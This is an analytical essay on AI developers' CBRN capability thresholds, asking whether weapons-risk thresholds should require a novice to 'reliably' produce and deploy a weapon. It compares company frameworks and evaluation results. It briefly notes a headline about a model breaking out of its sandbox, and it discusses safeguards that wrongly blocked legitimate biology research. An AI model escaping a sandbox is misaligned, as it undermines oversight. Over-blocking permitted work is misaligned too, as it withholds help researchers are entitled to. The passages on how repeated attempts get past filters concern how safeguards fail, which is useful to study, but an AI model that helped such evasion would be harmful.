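# Reliability as a Criterion for AI Weapons-Risk Thresholds

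## What reliability means in tests for weapons risk

Companies that build the most capable AI models test whether those models could help someone make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. They also announce in advance how much help a model could give before they would need stronger safeguards to release it. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* sets this threshold at instruction that would enable a non-expert in the subject to "reliably produce and deploy" such a weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a similar threshold for chemical and biological weapons but omits the word "reliably". A model meets that threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain the weapon and deploy it.

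The two wordings raise the question of whether a model's help must work dependably to count as dangerous, or whether it need only make a rare success more likely. The companies rarely discuss this in public. The answer affects which models get the stronger safeguards and what evaluators have to measure, because a single success in a test gives little idea of how often it would happen again.

### Frameworks, thresholds and tests

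A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a nonprofit research organisation that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve published by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their thresholds.

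The wording of these policies keeps changing. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, among others. In a separate document on its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the framework is still the foundation of its approach. The company has since said that it is rewriting the framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

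Nine of the twelve policies on METR's list contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, defined in a framework, at which stronger safeguards become mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, contrasts these with risk thresholds, which set numerical limits on the likelihood or severity of harm that a developer will accept. Capability is easier to measure than risk but a less direct guide to harm. The word "reliably" makes the distinction somewhat less clear because it adds a probability to a statement about ability.

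The Forum found that nearly all published thresholds for biological weapons are versions of the same criterion, that the model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. This gain is usually called uplift, which means how much better people do with the model than with a stated baseline, usually internet search. Developers write that the uplift must be "significant", "meaningful" or "material". The Forum concedes that these words are ambiguous and that each developer still has to judge how much uplift is too much.

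The person who gets the help is a novice, someone with at most basic technical training in the relevant field, but developers define that level quite differently. Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. G42, an Emirati AI company, describes an individual with only introductory biology experience, while Google refers to actors with low to medium resources, which depends on money and equipment as much as schooling. Amazon specifies only that the person is not a subject-matter expert, which could describe a working engineer or someone who gave up science at school. A model might help the engineer dependably and the other person hardly at all, so a success rate means little without knowing the background of the people who were tested.

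To find out whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which are structured tests of the abilities that would matter to an attacker. Question benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, and the model's answers are scored automatically. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model as an attacker might and judge what they get from it. In agent tasks, the model is given tools and a multi-step job to complete by itself. Uplift studies compare how two groups of people perform on the same task, one with the model and one without. Amazon and the Forum both advise against using any one of these methods alone to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

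A low score on a weapons-risk test can mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators did too little elicitation, which is the use of prompts, tools and tuning to bring out a model's full ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* recommends matching elicitation effort to what a realistic adversary could achieve. In notes on its policy's history, Anthropic (2026) admits that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, though it thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. In best-of-N, the evaluator runs the model N times and keeps the best answer. This helps find a model's upper limit, but it is a poor measure of reliability because it discards the failures.

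Refusals complicate the scoring further. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model for approved organisations only. It runs on the same weights as the company's main model, GPT-6 Astra, but declines fewer requests. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra refused 29.2% of a set of questions about biological risk and got 63.3% right, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right. OpenAI treats 80% on this test as an indication of its "High" level, which its framework defines by meaningful help to novices. GPT-Rosalind-6 scores just below 80% when only its correct answers count, but 85.0% when OpenAI counts each refusal as correct to allow for ability that safety training may hide.

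### Answers, people and the whole path

Reliability is the probability of success on a defined task, under stated conditions, over repeated attempts. An attempt is one complete try by a model or by a person using it. Amazon's threshold uses the word "reliably" without giving a number. Even with a number, it would still need to be clear what is supposed to succeed, because discussions of weapons risk easily confuse the model's answers, the people who act on them, and the whole course of events from a plan to the use of a weapon.

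A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. OpenAI's figure of 78.3% for GPT-Rosalind-6 comes from running the test 32 times and marking the model's most frequent answer to each question. This gives a stable score but hides some of the variation. A question that the model answers correctly in 17 of the 32 runs counts the same as one it answers correctly every time. If the model gives the right answer in ten runs and the same wrong answer in the other 22, the question counts as a failure, although a user who asked it once would have had nearly a one-in-three chance of getting the right answer. For a test of genomic data analysis, Infobae instead reports the success rate on a single attempt, which rose from 16.7% for the previous version to 37.7%. Evaluators also have more exact measures, pass@k for whether the model succeeds at least once in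 k attempts and pass^k for whether it succeeds in all of them.

Even when a model answers correctly, the user must know what to ask, be able to tell a good reply from a bad one and be able to carry it out. People differ in all of these abilities. Suppose half the novices in an uplift study complete the task with the model's help. Each of them may have had an even chance, in which case a second try would have produced a different set of successes. Or half of them might succeed every time and the rest never. If each participant tries only once, researchers cannot tell which is the case. The difference affects how to interpret a phrase like "enable a non-expert to reliably produce", because in the second case the model's help is entirely dependable for some non-experts and worthless to others.

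The path from plan to use is longer than any task in a study. The Frontier Model Forum divides the work into ideas, the acquisition of materials and equipment, design and formulation, and release, and it adds that a realistic assessment should count the protections that exist along the way, many of which have nothing to do with AI. If every stage must go right, the chance of the whole is the product of the chances of the stages:

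P(whole path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here each p is the probability that a stage succeeds, given that the earlier ones did. With five stages at 90% each, the whole path succeeds about 59% of the time. Someone with the time and money to repeat a failed stage will do better than that, and someone the police notice at the second stage will do worse. So a model can be highly reliable at helping with each stage, and its user's plan can still fail about two times in five.

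No developer can test the whole path directly. The closest substitute, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a threat simulation, has people work through a substantial part of a scenario with harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps. The organisers supply a laboratory, materials and a clearly stated goal, all of which an attacker would have to find alone. The success rate therefore describes people who did not face some of the difficulties an attacker would. The Forum also warns against reading too much into a failure, which may result from the study's design or a small number of participants.

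The reliability of an ability is separate from the repeatability of the test that measures it. A test is repeatable if evaluators who run it again in the same way get about the same result. A benchmark that gives a 2% success rate every time is a repeatable test of an unreliable ability. Chance alone can make a small study unrepeatable. If the true success rate among novices is 10%, a group of 20 has about a 12% chance of producing no successes, and the evaluators could conclude that the model is useless.

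Differences in set-up also make measurements less trustworthy. On the day it released GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published score on one biology test from 61.6% to 59.2%, though the model had not changed. The outside evaluator, SecureBio, had obtained the higher score with web search switched on but had tested the comparison models without it. To guard against such problems, the Forum recommends several runs with varied prompts, the same protocol for every model compared, and samples large enough to detect an effect. These precautions make the measurement more trustworthy but don't change how dependably the model performs.

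### Uplift and reliability

Uplift and reliability are different quantities, though a single study can measure both. If a novice succeeds with probability p₀ using the baseline resources and p₁ using the model, then reliability for the person using the model is p₁. Uplift compares p₁ with p₀, either as a difference (p₁ − p₀) or as a ratio (p₁ / p₀).

If a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 2%, it doubles the expected number of successes for a given number of attempts, but 98 attempts in 100 still fail, and nobody would call that reliable. If a model raises the chance from 85% to 90%, successes increase by only about 6%. Most people would call a 90% success rate reliable, but the novice was nearly there without the model. The second increase is five times as large as the first in percentage points, but much smaller as a ratio. A developer who promises to act on "significant"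 uplift without saying which measure it means hasn't specified which of these models it would act on.

Uplift also depends on the choice of baseline. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon compares its models with other publicly available research and tools. As public tools improve, p₀ rises, and a new model's uplift over them may shrink even while the people who use it succeed more often. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as a shifting goalpost that can mask a dangerous growth in absolute capability. A fixed baseline year avoids the problem but becomes less realistic over time. Reliability can be measured without a baseline, but it doesn't show how much of the success is due to the model.

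A model that raised novices' chance of success from 1% to 90% would cross the threshold under any of the published wordings. The wordings lead to different results when the uplift is large but success remains rare, or when success is likely but the model adds little to it. Developers have taken three positions on such cases.

Amazon requires dependable success as well as material uplift. Most other developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, set their thresholds at significant or meaningful help and do not say how often that help must lead to a weapon. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* likewise defines its thresholds by the level of uplift towards a threat scenario, although an earlier Meta framework included a scenario in which small groups could "consistently execute" laboratory protocols. Google, in the version of its framework that METR reproduces, uses the additional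 expected harm at severe scale, which depends on the probability of success, the number of attempts and the harm from each success.

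## The case for requiring reliable production and deployment

Amazon's threshold for CBRN weapons contains several conditions, and a model has to meet all of them before Amazon's promise of extra safeguards applies.

### The conditions in Amazon's threshold

The model must be capable of "expert-level, interactive instruction". The word "interactive" seems meant to distinguish the model from a textbook, which can be expert-level but can't respond to a reader whose experiment has gone wrong. The phrase describes teaching, so it fits poorly with a model that does the work itself by operating laboratory equipment. OpenAI dealt with that case separately in the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025, where its "Critical" level includes a model that could complete the production of a biological threat without human intervention.

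The instruction must also provide material uplift over public research and tools. Amazon says in a footnote that uplift studies can measure this, but gives no minimum uplift.

In Amazon's threshold, the person who gets the help is a "non-subject matter expert" with no stated budget, deadline or team. Anthropic's threshold in the Frontier Model Forum's list was more specific and assumed attackers with funding and up to a year, but no initial expertise. Those details affect judgements of reliability, because someone who would fail in a week might succeed in a year. Amazon also has no separate threshold for help to experts, while Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all had one in some form. Amazon's wording therefore wouldn't cover a model that made a trained specialist far more dangerous but was no use to beginners.

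In Amazon's wording, "reliably" describes what the person achieves, so a model whose answers were nearly always right would not meet the threshold if most non-experts could not carry them out. The person must also succeed at both production and deployment, whereas OpenAI's "High" level applies once novices can create a known threat, whether or not they could use it. If a model raised the chance of successful production to 90% but left the chance of successful deployment at 50%, its user would have a 45% chance of doing both, which few people would call reliable.

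Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks does not include an explicit reliability requirement. It covers a model that would enable a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of the field, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. Amazon does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that rerunning faulty software takes almost no time or materials, whereas a failed attempt at a weapon uses up both.

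Amazon also refers to reliability when describing its safeguards. The company will not release a model that has crossed a threshold if the safeguards cannot adequately reduce the risk, "e.g., by preventing reliable elicitation of the capability by malicious actors". This wording seems to tolerate safeguards that occasionally fail, even though a model past the threshold can, by Amazon's own definition, make a non-expert dependably dangerous. The tolerance is harder to justify here than in the threshold itself, because asking a model again takes little effort. Someone whose requests get past a filter one time in twenty has about a 64% chance of getting through at least once in twenty independent tries, unless the company notices and closes the account.

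Amazon does not appear to have revised this wording, although it promised to revisit the framework at least once a year. A December 2025 copy of METR's online list of company policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, includes later updates for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none for Amazon. A month later, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli et al., 2026) still cited the 2025 document and restated the same threshold.

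### How Amazon tested its Nova models

Amazon's published evaluations give some idea of what the threshold means in practice. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi et al., 2025) covers Amazon's most capable multimodal model at the time. The 2026 report covers Nova 2.0 Lite, a newer reasoning model. Both teams work for Amazon, and both concluded that their model was below the CBRN threshold and safe to release.

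The first tests were question benchmarks. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench test whether a model can find and correct mistakes in laboratory procedures, and the Virology Capabilities Test covers harder troubleshooting. The scores in the table come from the later report by Krishna and colleagues, which also includes the older Nova 1.0 Pro.

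| Benchmark | Nova 1.0 Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| WMDP, chemistry | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| ProtocolQA | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| BioLP-Bench | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.29 |

Both newer models did better on the virology test than expert virologists with internet access, who average 22.1%, but solved only about a quarter of the problems on BioLP-Bench. These figures do not measure how dependable the models are, because an average does not reveal whether a model solves the same problems every time. The scores for Nova 2.0 Lite are also its best from three reasoning modes.

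For the human part of the evaluation, Amazon hired an outside assessor, Nemesys Insights. In the Nova Premier study, Nemesys gave the model 120 prompts, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and delivery systems. Three experts "blind-scored" each response, apparently without knowing its source or each other's marks. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 directly. The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but only 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys judged that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological threats.

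This exercise measured the quality of written answers. Krishna and colleagues do not describe any novices trying to use the answers or any repeated runs of the same prompt. The questions about delivery systems came closest to testing deployment, but a good answer to such a question does not show that a person could carry it out. The gap between accuracy and completeness may be important for novices, who are less able than experts to notice a missing step, but the study did not test this.

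The Nova 2.0 Lite study was much larger, with nearly 800 participants. Nemesys found that the model stayed below the overall CBRN threshold but gave "meaningful performance uplift" in the radiological domain, where it improved the scientific and technical parts of attack planning. Krishna and colleagues do not report the participants' backgrounds, their success rates with and without the model, or whether anyone attempted a task more than once. They mention planning but not physical work or simulated deployment. The study therefore provides evidence of uplift, but the published summary is too brief for outsiders to check and includes no measure of reliability.

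The two studies also may not have fully tested the models' abilities. Nova Premier was still refusing requests when Nemesys tested it. The later report takes the low-risk findings for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as confirmation that Amazon's existing safety systems work. That would make sense in a test of safeguards, which Amazon's framework treats as a separate evaluation, but the findings are weaker evidence of what the underlying model could do for a novice who got around those safeguards.

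Amazon responded to the radiological finding by adding filters and monitoring for the relevant topics, even though Nemesys had placed the model below Amazon's threshold. Uplift in planning was enough to prompt some action, without any demonstration that a non-expert could reliably produce or deploy anything.

### Meta's change of wording

Meta once used a similar idea and then removed it for chemical and biological weapons. Version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) listed threat scenarios, or ways that particular kinds of people might bring about a catastrophe. In one, small cells of people with low or moderate skill could "consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols". In another under the same heading, similar people acquired enough scientific and operational ability to "succeed" at complex chemical and biological workflows, with no mention of consistency.

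A model could therefore count as dangerous without meeting the consistency condition. It reached Meta's "critical" level if it uniquely enabled any one scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that model. It reached the "high" level, at which Meta promised not to release it, if it gave significant uplift towards a scenario without fully enabling one. A model that helped people progress towards consistent laboratory work could thus be too risky to release even if no one had yet achieved consistency.

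The second version, published in 2026 as the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, replaces the scenario about consistent execution in this domain with one in which low- and moderate-skill cells acquire capabilities that increase the impact of attacks that would otherwise do little harm. Meta also removed the word "operational" from the remaining scenario about workflows, which now requires only sufficient scientific capabilities. The general test changed from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario to whether it could "substantially contribute" to one, although the definition of the critical level still refers to unique enablement. All of these edits make the threshold easier to reach. Meta gives no specific reason for dropping "consistently", so the change does not establish that the company tried the criterion and found it unworkable.

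Meta kept the language of reliability for cyberattacks, where one of its catastrophic outcomes is still the automated discovery and "reliable exploitation" of critical vulnerabilities in popular software. Amazon does the reverse, using the word in its CBRN threshold but not in its cyber one, which suggests that the two companies have different views of where reliability matters.

Meta's cyber tests also show how loosely a developer can use the term "reliable". The company bases its "high" rating on "reliable and consistent success" at realistic, difficult challenges, and gives the example of a model that completes at least one of them at pass@10 without triggering the standard defences. A model could fail nine of its ten attempts and still fit this example, though one success in ten is closer to a single demonstration than to reliability in the ordinary sense.

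### Why require dependable success?

Amazon's main text gives no reason for the word "reliably", so its defenders have to infer one. The closest published rationale is from the Frontier Model Forum, which notes that Amazon's and Meta's wording covers "real-world operational feasibility" as well as uplift in theoretical knowledge. The Forum thinks feasibility may be important in judging whether harm is plausible. It also warns that information alone may not get an attacker past practical obstacles such as getting access to a laboratory and dangerous materials.

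A defender of this requirement could argue that a threshold should be set as close to the harm as possible, since people die from weapons that someone has finished and used. An impressive answer to a question, or even one successful laboratory step, may produce no weapon if the person cannot complete the remaining steps. Meta reasoned similarly in its first framework. It tested whether a model would enable an essential part of the path to a catastrophe, because otherwise that part would remain a barrier. Meta wanted to avoid "over-ascribing risk" based on a particular capability alone.

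Another reconstructed argument is that unreliable instruction may be of little use to a novice. In a project with five steps, a model might offer two plausible methods for each step, only one of them correct. An expert could discard the wrong methods, but a novice who learns only at the end whether the whole project has worked would face 32 possible combinations. The internet already supplies plenty of advice of mixed quality, so a model that produces more of it may add little. On this view, the dangerous change comes when the model is dependable enough that the novice no longer needs the judgement to sort good advice from bad.

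This argument is much weaker when errors show up at once. If the novice could tell after each step whether it had worked, they would need at most ten tries to get through all five, and an interactive model might help them work out what went wrong. Unreliable advice is still a serious obstacle when errors stay hidden until late. Amazon's own threshold requires the instruction to be interactive, and that kind of help could make an initially unreliable plan succeed.

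A failed attempt can also use up materials that are hard to replace, and each new purchase or accident gives the police a chance to notice. People who want to cause harm may prefer a cruder method that they expect to work. If so, few of them might try to use a model that rarely leads to success, and the number of attempts would rise sharply only once success became dependable. This is plausible, but neither Amazon nor the Forum offers evidence about how attackers choose, and a group that overestimated its chances would try anyway.

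The last argument is that acting too early could hinder useful research. The Frontier Model Forum points out that the same abilities that could help an attacker may speed up the discovery of medicines and improve biological manufacturing. Amazon's safeguards include removing hazardous material from training data and blocking or altering risky prompts. Removing data before training withholds it from every user, including vaccine researchers. OpenAI's decision to offer approved organisations GPT-Rosalind-6, which refuses fewer requests than its general model, suggests that some scientists find such restrictions a burden. If a low threshold put these limits on every model that gave a novice occasional help, it would certainly hinder research but might improve safety only slightly.

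Removing whole areas of biology from a model would seriously restrict legitimate use, while a narrow filter, or wider access for people whose identity the company has checked, would restrict it much less. Amazon added radiological filters to Nova 2.0 Lite without waiting for proof of reliable weapon production. It evidently considered the effect on legitimate use acceptable, though it published no figures on how many legitimate requests the filters blocked. Concern about restricting legitimate use therefore supports a high threshold for drastic measures more strongly than it supports one for all measures.

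### Undefined terms and late proof

Amazon does not define "reliably", which is the term's obvious weakness. The threshold specifies no success rate, number of attempts or reference population. Suppose that in an uplift study 20 of 40 novices completed a realistic task with a model's help and only two of 40 did so without it. That is a tenfold increase, but two evaluators could read Amazon's sentence carefully and still disagree about whether a 50% success rate is reliable. Amazon's senior leadership, which reviews any evaluation above a threshold, would have no written standard to settle the disagreement, nor would an outsider who suspected the company of setting the standard after seeing the result.

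Defenders of Amazon's wording can fairly reply that the alternatives are no more exact. Other developers rely on words such as "significant", and Meta said in 2025 that the science of evaluation could not yet support definitive numbers for uplift. Amazon's wording is still imprecise, though, because it leaves both "material" and "reliably" undefined, and a model can fail to qualify on either.

Reliability is easier to define than significance because it is already a probability. Amazon could specify the kind of person, the time and money available, the number of attempts and the required success rate. Anthropic did part of this with its older assumption of funding and up to a year's work. Meta has published numbers for the reliability of its safeguards. It requires "reliable refusal" from high-risk models and gives, as an illustration, refusal or a safe response in at least 80% of cases on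 a test of biological-weapons questions, and at least 40% under a typical set of adversarial attacks. Readers may well think these figures are too low, but they can dispute them because Meta published them.

Amazon's threshold also doesn't match its main method of testing. The company's "maximal capability evaluations" are meant to find the outer bounds of a model's dangerous abilities under favourable conditions, whereas the threshold depends on how regularly people succeed. A model that gave one brilliant answer among many poor ones could look alarming on the test but harmless by the threshold's standard. An evaluator who treated that answer as proof that the model had crossed the threshold would be ignoring the word "reliably", while one who dismissed it for lack of repetition would be ignoring the purpose of a maximal test.

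Maximal testing and a reliability requirement can be partly reconciled. Evaluators could search for the most effective settings, prompts and tools, then measure how often the model succeeds when people use that set-up repeatedly. An attacker who found a good configuration would presumably keep using it, so its success rate is the relevant one. Choosing Nova 2.0 Lite's best reasoning mode is a reasonable start to such a process, but Amazon does not describe the rest. A poor result in a well-run maximal test is good evidence that a model is not reliably dangerous, because a model that cannot do a task under the best conditions cannot do it reliably. A strong result does not show whether the model is reliably dangerous, though this is the case in which the company most needs to know.

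The most serious objection is that proof of reliability may come too late. A single alarming result can appear in an afternoon, but showing that non-experts succeed regularly takes many people and repeated attempts. Reliable deployment is even harder to show, because no responsible evaluator will test a real weapon on a population. If Amazon waited for direct evidence of everything in its threshold, some of that evidence might have to come from attacks. Meanwhile, the model would be on sale and could reach thousands of potential attackers before a careful study was finished.

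Amazon's commitments allow it to infer dependable success from partial evidence rather than wait for direct proof. It commits to evaluations "as closely correlated to the Critical Capability Thresholds as possible", to testing during training and before release, and to retesting before major updates. Its record of acting on partial evidence is mixed. After the radiological finding, it strengthened Nova 2.0 Lite's safeguards. After Nemesys found that Nova Premier already had a necessary part of the biological capability, the report by Krishna and colleagues promised more rigorous studies for future models but described no new safeguard for Nova Premier.

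An intermediate level would make early action depend less on Amazon's discretion. The Frontier Model Forum notes that several frameworks have tiers that trigger safeguards well before risk becomes intolerable, but Amazon has only one threshold for CBRN weapons. Meta's cyber procedure uses a provisional rating instead. A model that scores below 75% at pass@10 in every category of simple challenges stays at "moderate or lower" risk. If it reaches 75% in any category, it is provisionally rated "high", and Meta will not deploy it in the proposed form until harder tests have settled the question. If every challenge were equally difficult and every attempt independent, a model could reach 75% with a success rate of only about 13% per attempt, so the provisional rating applies well before the model performs reliably. A similar rule for CBRN weapons would let Amazon keep "reliably" in its final threshold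 and still restrict a model while the evidence was incomplete, though it would sometimes hold back a model that later turned out to be harmless.

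## The case for a threshold without reliability

Most developers avoid the problem of proof coming late by setting their thresholds at significant help, whether or not that help reliably leads to a weapon.

### The wording in company policies and in law

The table compares the thresholds that four developers apply to people without specialist training. The first row comes from the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, and the others come from METR's compilation. For OpenAI and Microsoft, the table describes the level each company calls "High". Magic, which develops AI models for programming, presents its threshold as illustrative.

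| Developer | Person who gets the help | Kind of help | Names both production and deployment? | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds | Significant help | Yes | None stated |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful counterfactual assistance | No, production only | Tools available in 2021 |
| Microsoft | Medium-skilled people, such as those with a scientific or technical education | Meaningful uplift | Yes | None stated |
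| Magic | Non-experts | Expert-level guidance | No, production only | None stated |

"Counterfactual" assistance is help that the person would not have had without the model. Only OpenAI states what the person could have used instead. In the Frontier Model Forum's list of May 2025, Anthropic compared people with full access to a model to people with the online resources of 2023, but its current threshold omits this comparison. The current threshold does set a minimum severity by requiring that the weapon have "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

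Of the four companies, Magic comes closest to Amazon's demand for a working result, since its threshold describes a non-expert who "can synthesize a viable pandemic agent" with the model's help. But "can" might describe someone who succeeds once in ten tries. Magic's threshold for cyberattacks is more explicit about probability. In one example, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million for computing power has "a substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure. A developer could write a weapons threshold in the same way, with a deadline, a budget and a chance of success well short of certainty.

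Anthropic also recommends that once a model has crossed the threshold, developers should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" by using the model or stealing it. This standard concerns an increase in likelihood, so making a rare success less rare is enough to matter. Anthropic does use the word "reliably" when discussing attackers, saying that safeguards should be difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". Like Amazon, it accepts that a filter may occasionally fail.

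Regulators have left reliability out as well. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to assess risks including CBRN attacks. According to METR's excerpts, the definition of the CBRN risk covers "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" at any stage from a weapon's design to its use. Microsoft uses almost the same phrase only for its highest risk level, "Critical", at which a model significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person. A model could therefore pose a risk that the Code covers well before it reached Microsoft's highest level.

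California's Senate Bill 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by "expert-level assistance" in the creation or release of a CBRN weapon. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition sets no minimum for the user's chance of success. Amazon also uses the phrase "expert-level", but it requires help with both production and deployment, while in California help with either is enough.

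Neither text requires Amazon to change its wording, because both let developers define their own thresholds. A developer whose threshold requires reliability could still find that a model poses a risk in the legal sense but falls below that threshold.

### Why partial help might be enough

Partial help matters most when many people might use it. If a model raised a would-be attacker's chance of success from 0.5% to 1.5%, and 1,000 people each made one attempt, it would add about ten successes. If only five people tried, it would add 0.05 on average. Nobody knows how many people would try, and the argument is much weaker if very few would. But a popular model, unlike a skilled accomplice, can give the same help to everyone who might want it.

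An average success rate can also hide a model's effect on the people who pose the most risk. For example, one novice in 50 might already have a laboratory, money and patience, and lack only someone to explain why an attempt failed. A model that supplied the explanation might raise that person's chance of success from almost none to good, without helping the other 49. A study of all 50 would find a success rate of around 2%, and its organisers would reasonably call the help unreliable. But real attackers are not a random sample of novices, and those who go ahead may be the ones who already have most of what they need.

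The Frontier Model Forum describes dangerous assistance as help that meaningfully reduces the expertise, resources or time a low-skilled attacker would need. An attacker who needs one year for a project instead of three may still be more likely to fail than succeed, but is more dangerous because they are less likely to give up or run out of money.

Developers also need time to build safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic described four layers of protection that its teams were still developing: controls on who could use the model, classifiers that screen prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of past conversations, and procedures for finding and patching ways around the other layers. It activated them in May 2025, at least seven months after the work had started. A developer that began such work only after a study had demonstrated reliable weapon production would have to keep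 its model off the market for months or sell it without adequate protection.

Testing creates a further problem, because evaluators have to work with harmless substitutes for a real weapon. If the threshold requires a finished weapon, evaluators need evidence about every step of the path to show that a model has crossed it, but only one uncertain step to conclude that it has not. Even honest evaluators will therefore tend to conclude that the model is below the threshold. A threshold of significant help reduces this bias, since help with one difficult stage may be enough to cross it. Some bias remains in policies such as Anthropic's, which still require help with both making and deploying the weapon.

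The remaining argument is that a missed danger costs more than a false alarm. Let q be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the cost of leaving a dangerous model without safeguards, and F the cost of restricting a harmless one. Safeguards are worth having when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, which is the same as:

q > F / (F + M)

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, a developer should apply safeguards once it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that the model is dangerous. If the safeguards would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold rises to about 2%. These numbers are invented, and a developer that thought false alarms were nearly as bad as missed dangers would wait for much stronger evidence. But with any ratio that seems plausible for a weapon that could kill thousands of people, the developer should act long before it is confident that the model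 is dangerous.

False alarms do hinder legitimate research. Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, blocked many legitimate biology requests. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company cut the number of blocks by about 85% in August 2026 but continued to bar work in fields such as virology and toxicology. The size of the cut suggests that much of the original blocking affected harmless research. Blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic said that the newer safeguards were equally robust.

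Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. When it does, another Anthropic model, Opus 5, answers instead, and organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser restrictions. These arrangements make a false alarm less harmful. A developer can also partly reverse a false alarm, as the reductions since August show, but cannot reverse an attack.

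### Acting before the evidence is complete

Under its original policy, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain capability level. It introduced them for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, without having established that the model exceeded that level.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that the company tested Opus 4 with methods that included trials with people, expert red-teaming and virology tasks. Anthropic could not rule out the level of uplift that called for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections, so it deployed Opus 4 with those protections. In a press report that Longterm Wiki reproduces, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said that the model had advised novices on biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had. He suggested that a novice might succeed in producing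 a pathogen comparable to COVID with the model's help, but he gave no success rate.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a web browser and run code for its user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry and switched on the associated safeguards, while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system met that threshold. It did the same with the reasoning model in GPT-5, according to that model's system card. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents, has preserved OpenAI's statement that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach".

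These decisions concern how sure a company must be that a model has crossed a threshold, not where the threshold lies. Amazon could take the same approach without changing its policy by adding safeguards whenever it could not rule out that a non-expert would reliably succeed. Precaution alone therefore doesn't settle whether "reliably" belongs in a threshold.

A company that follows a precautionary rule would usually add safeguards earlier if its threshold left out reliability. Significant help is harder to rule out than reliable production and deployment, because evaluators would have to show that the model adds little even for the novices it helps most.

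If developers must act whenever they cannot rule out danger, their decisions depend partly on how good their tests are. A company whose poor tests leave the danger uncertain might restrict a weak model that a company with better tests could release freely. The rule also gives developers less reason to invest in tests that would only confirm a decision they had already made. Anthropic and OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing results from several kinds of test alongside their decisions, which at least lets outsiders judge how strong the suspicion was.

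### Determinations in 2026

Anthropic now divides the risk into two categories. CB-1, the novice threshold in the table, covers known chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons that could cause harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. According to hugobowne's *CB Threat Models*, Anthropic considered that Claude Mythos Preview had "likely crossed" the CB-1 threshold.

In its June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the underlying model met CB-1 but not CB-2. It described the CB-2 conclusion as much less clear than for previous models, and it applied protective measures for both categories. It reached the same conclusions in its July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5. For the smaller Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that the uplift to people who otherwise could not develop such weapons was limited, though it acknowledged some uncertainty.

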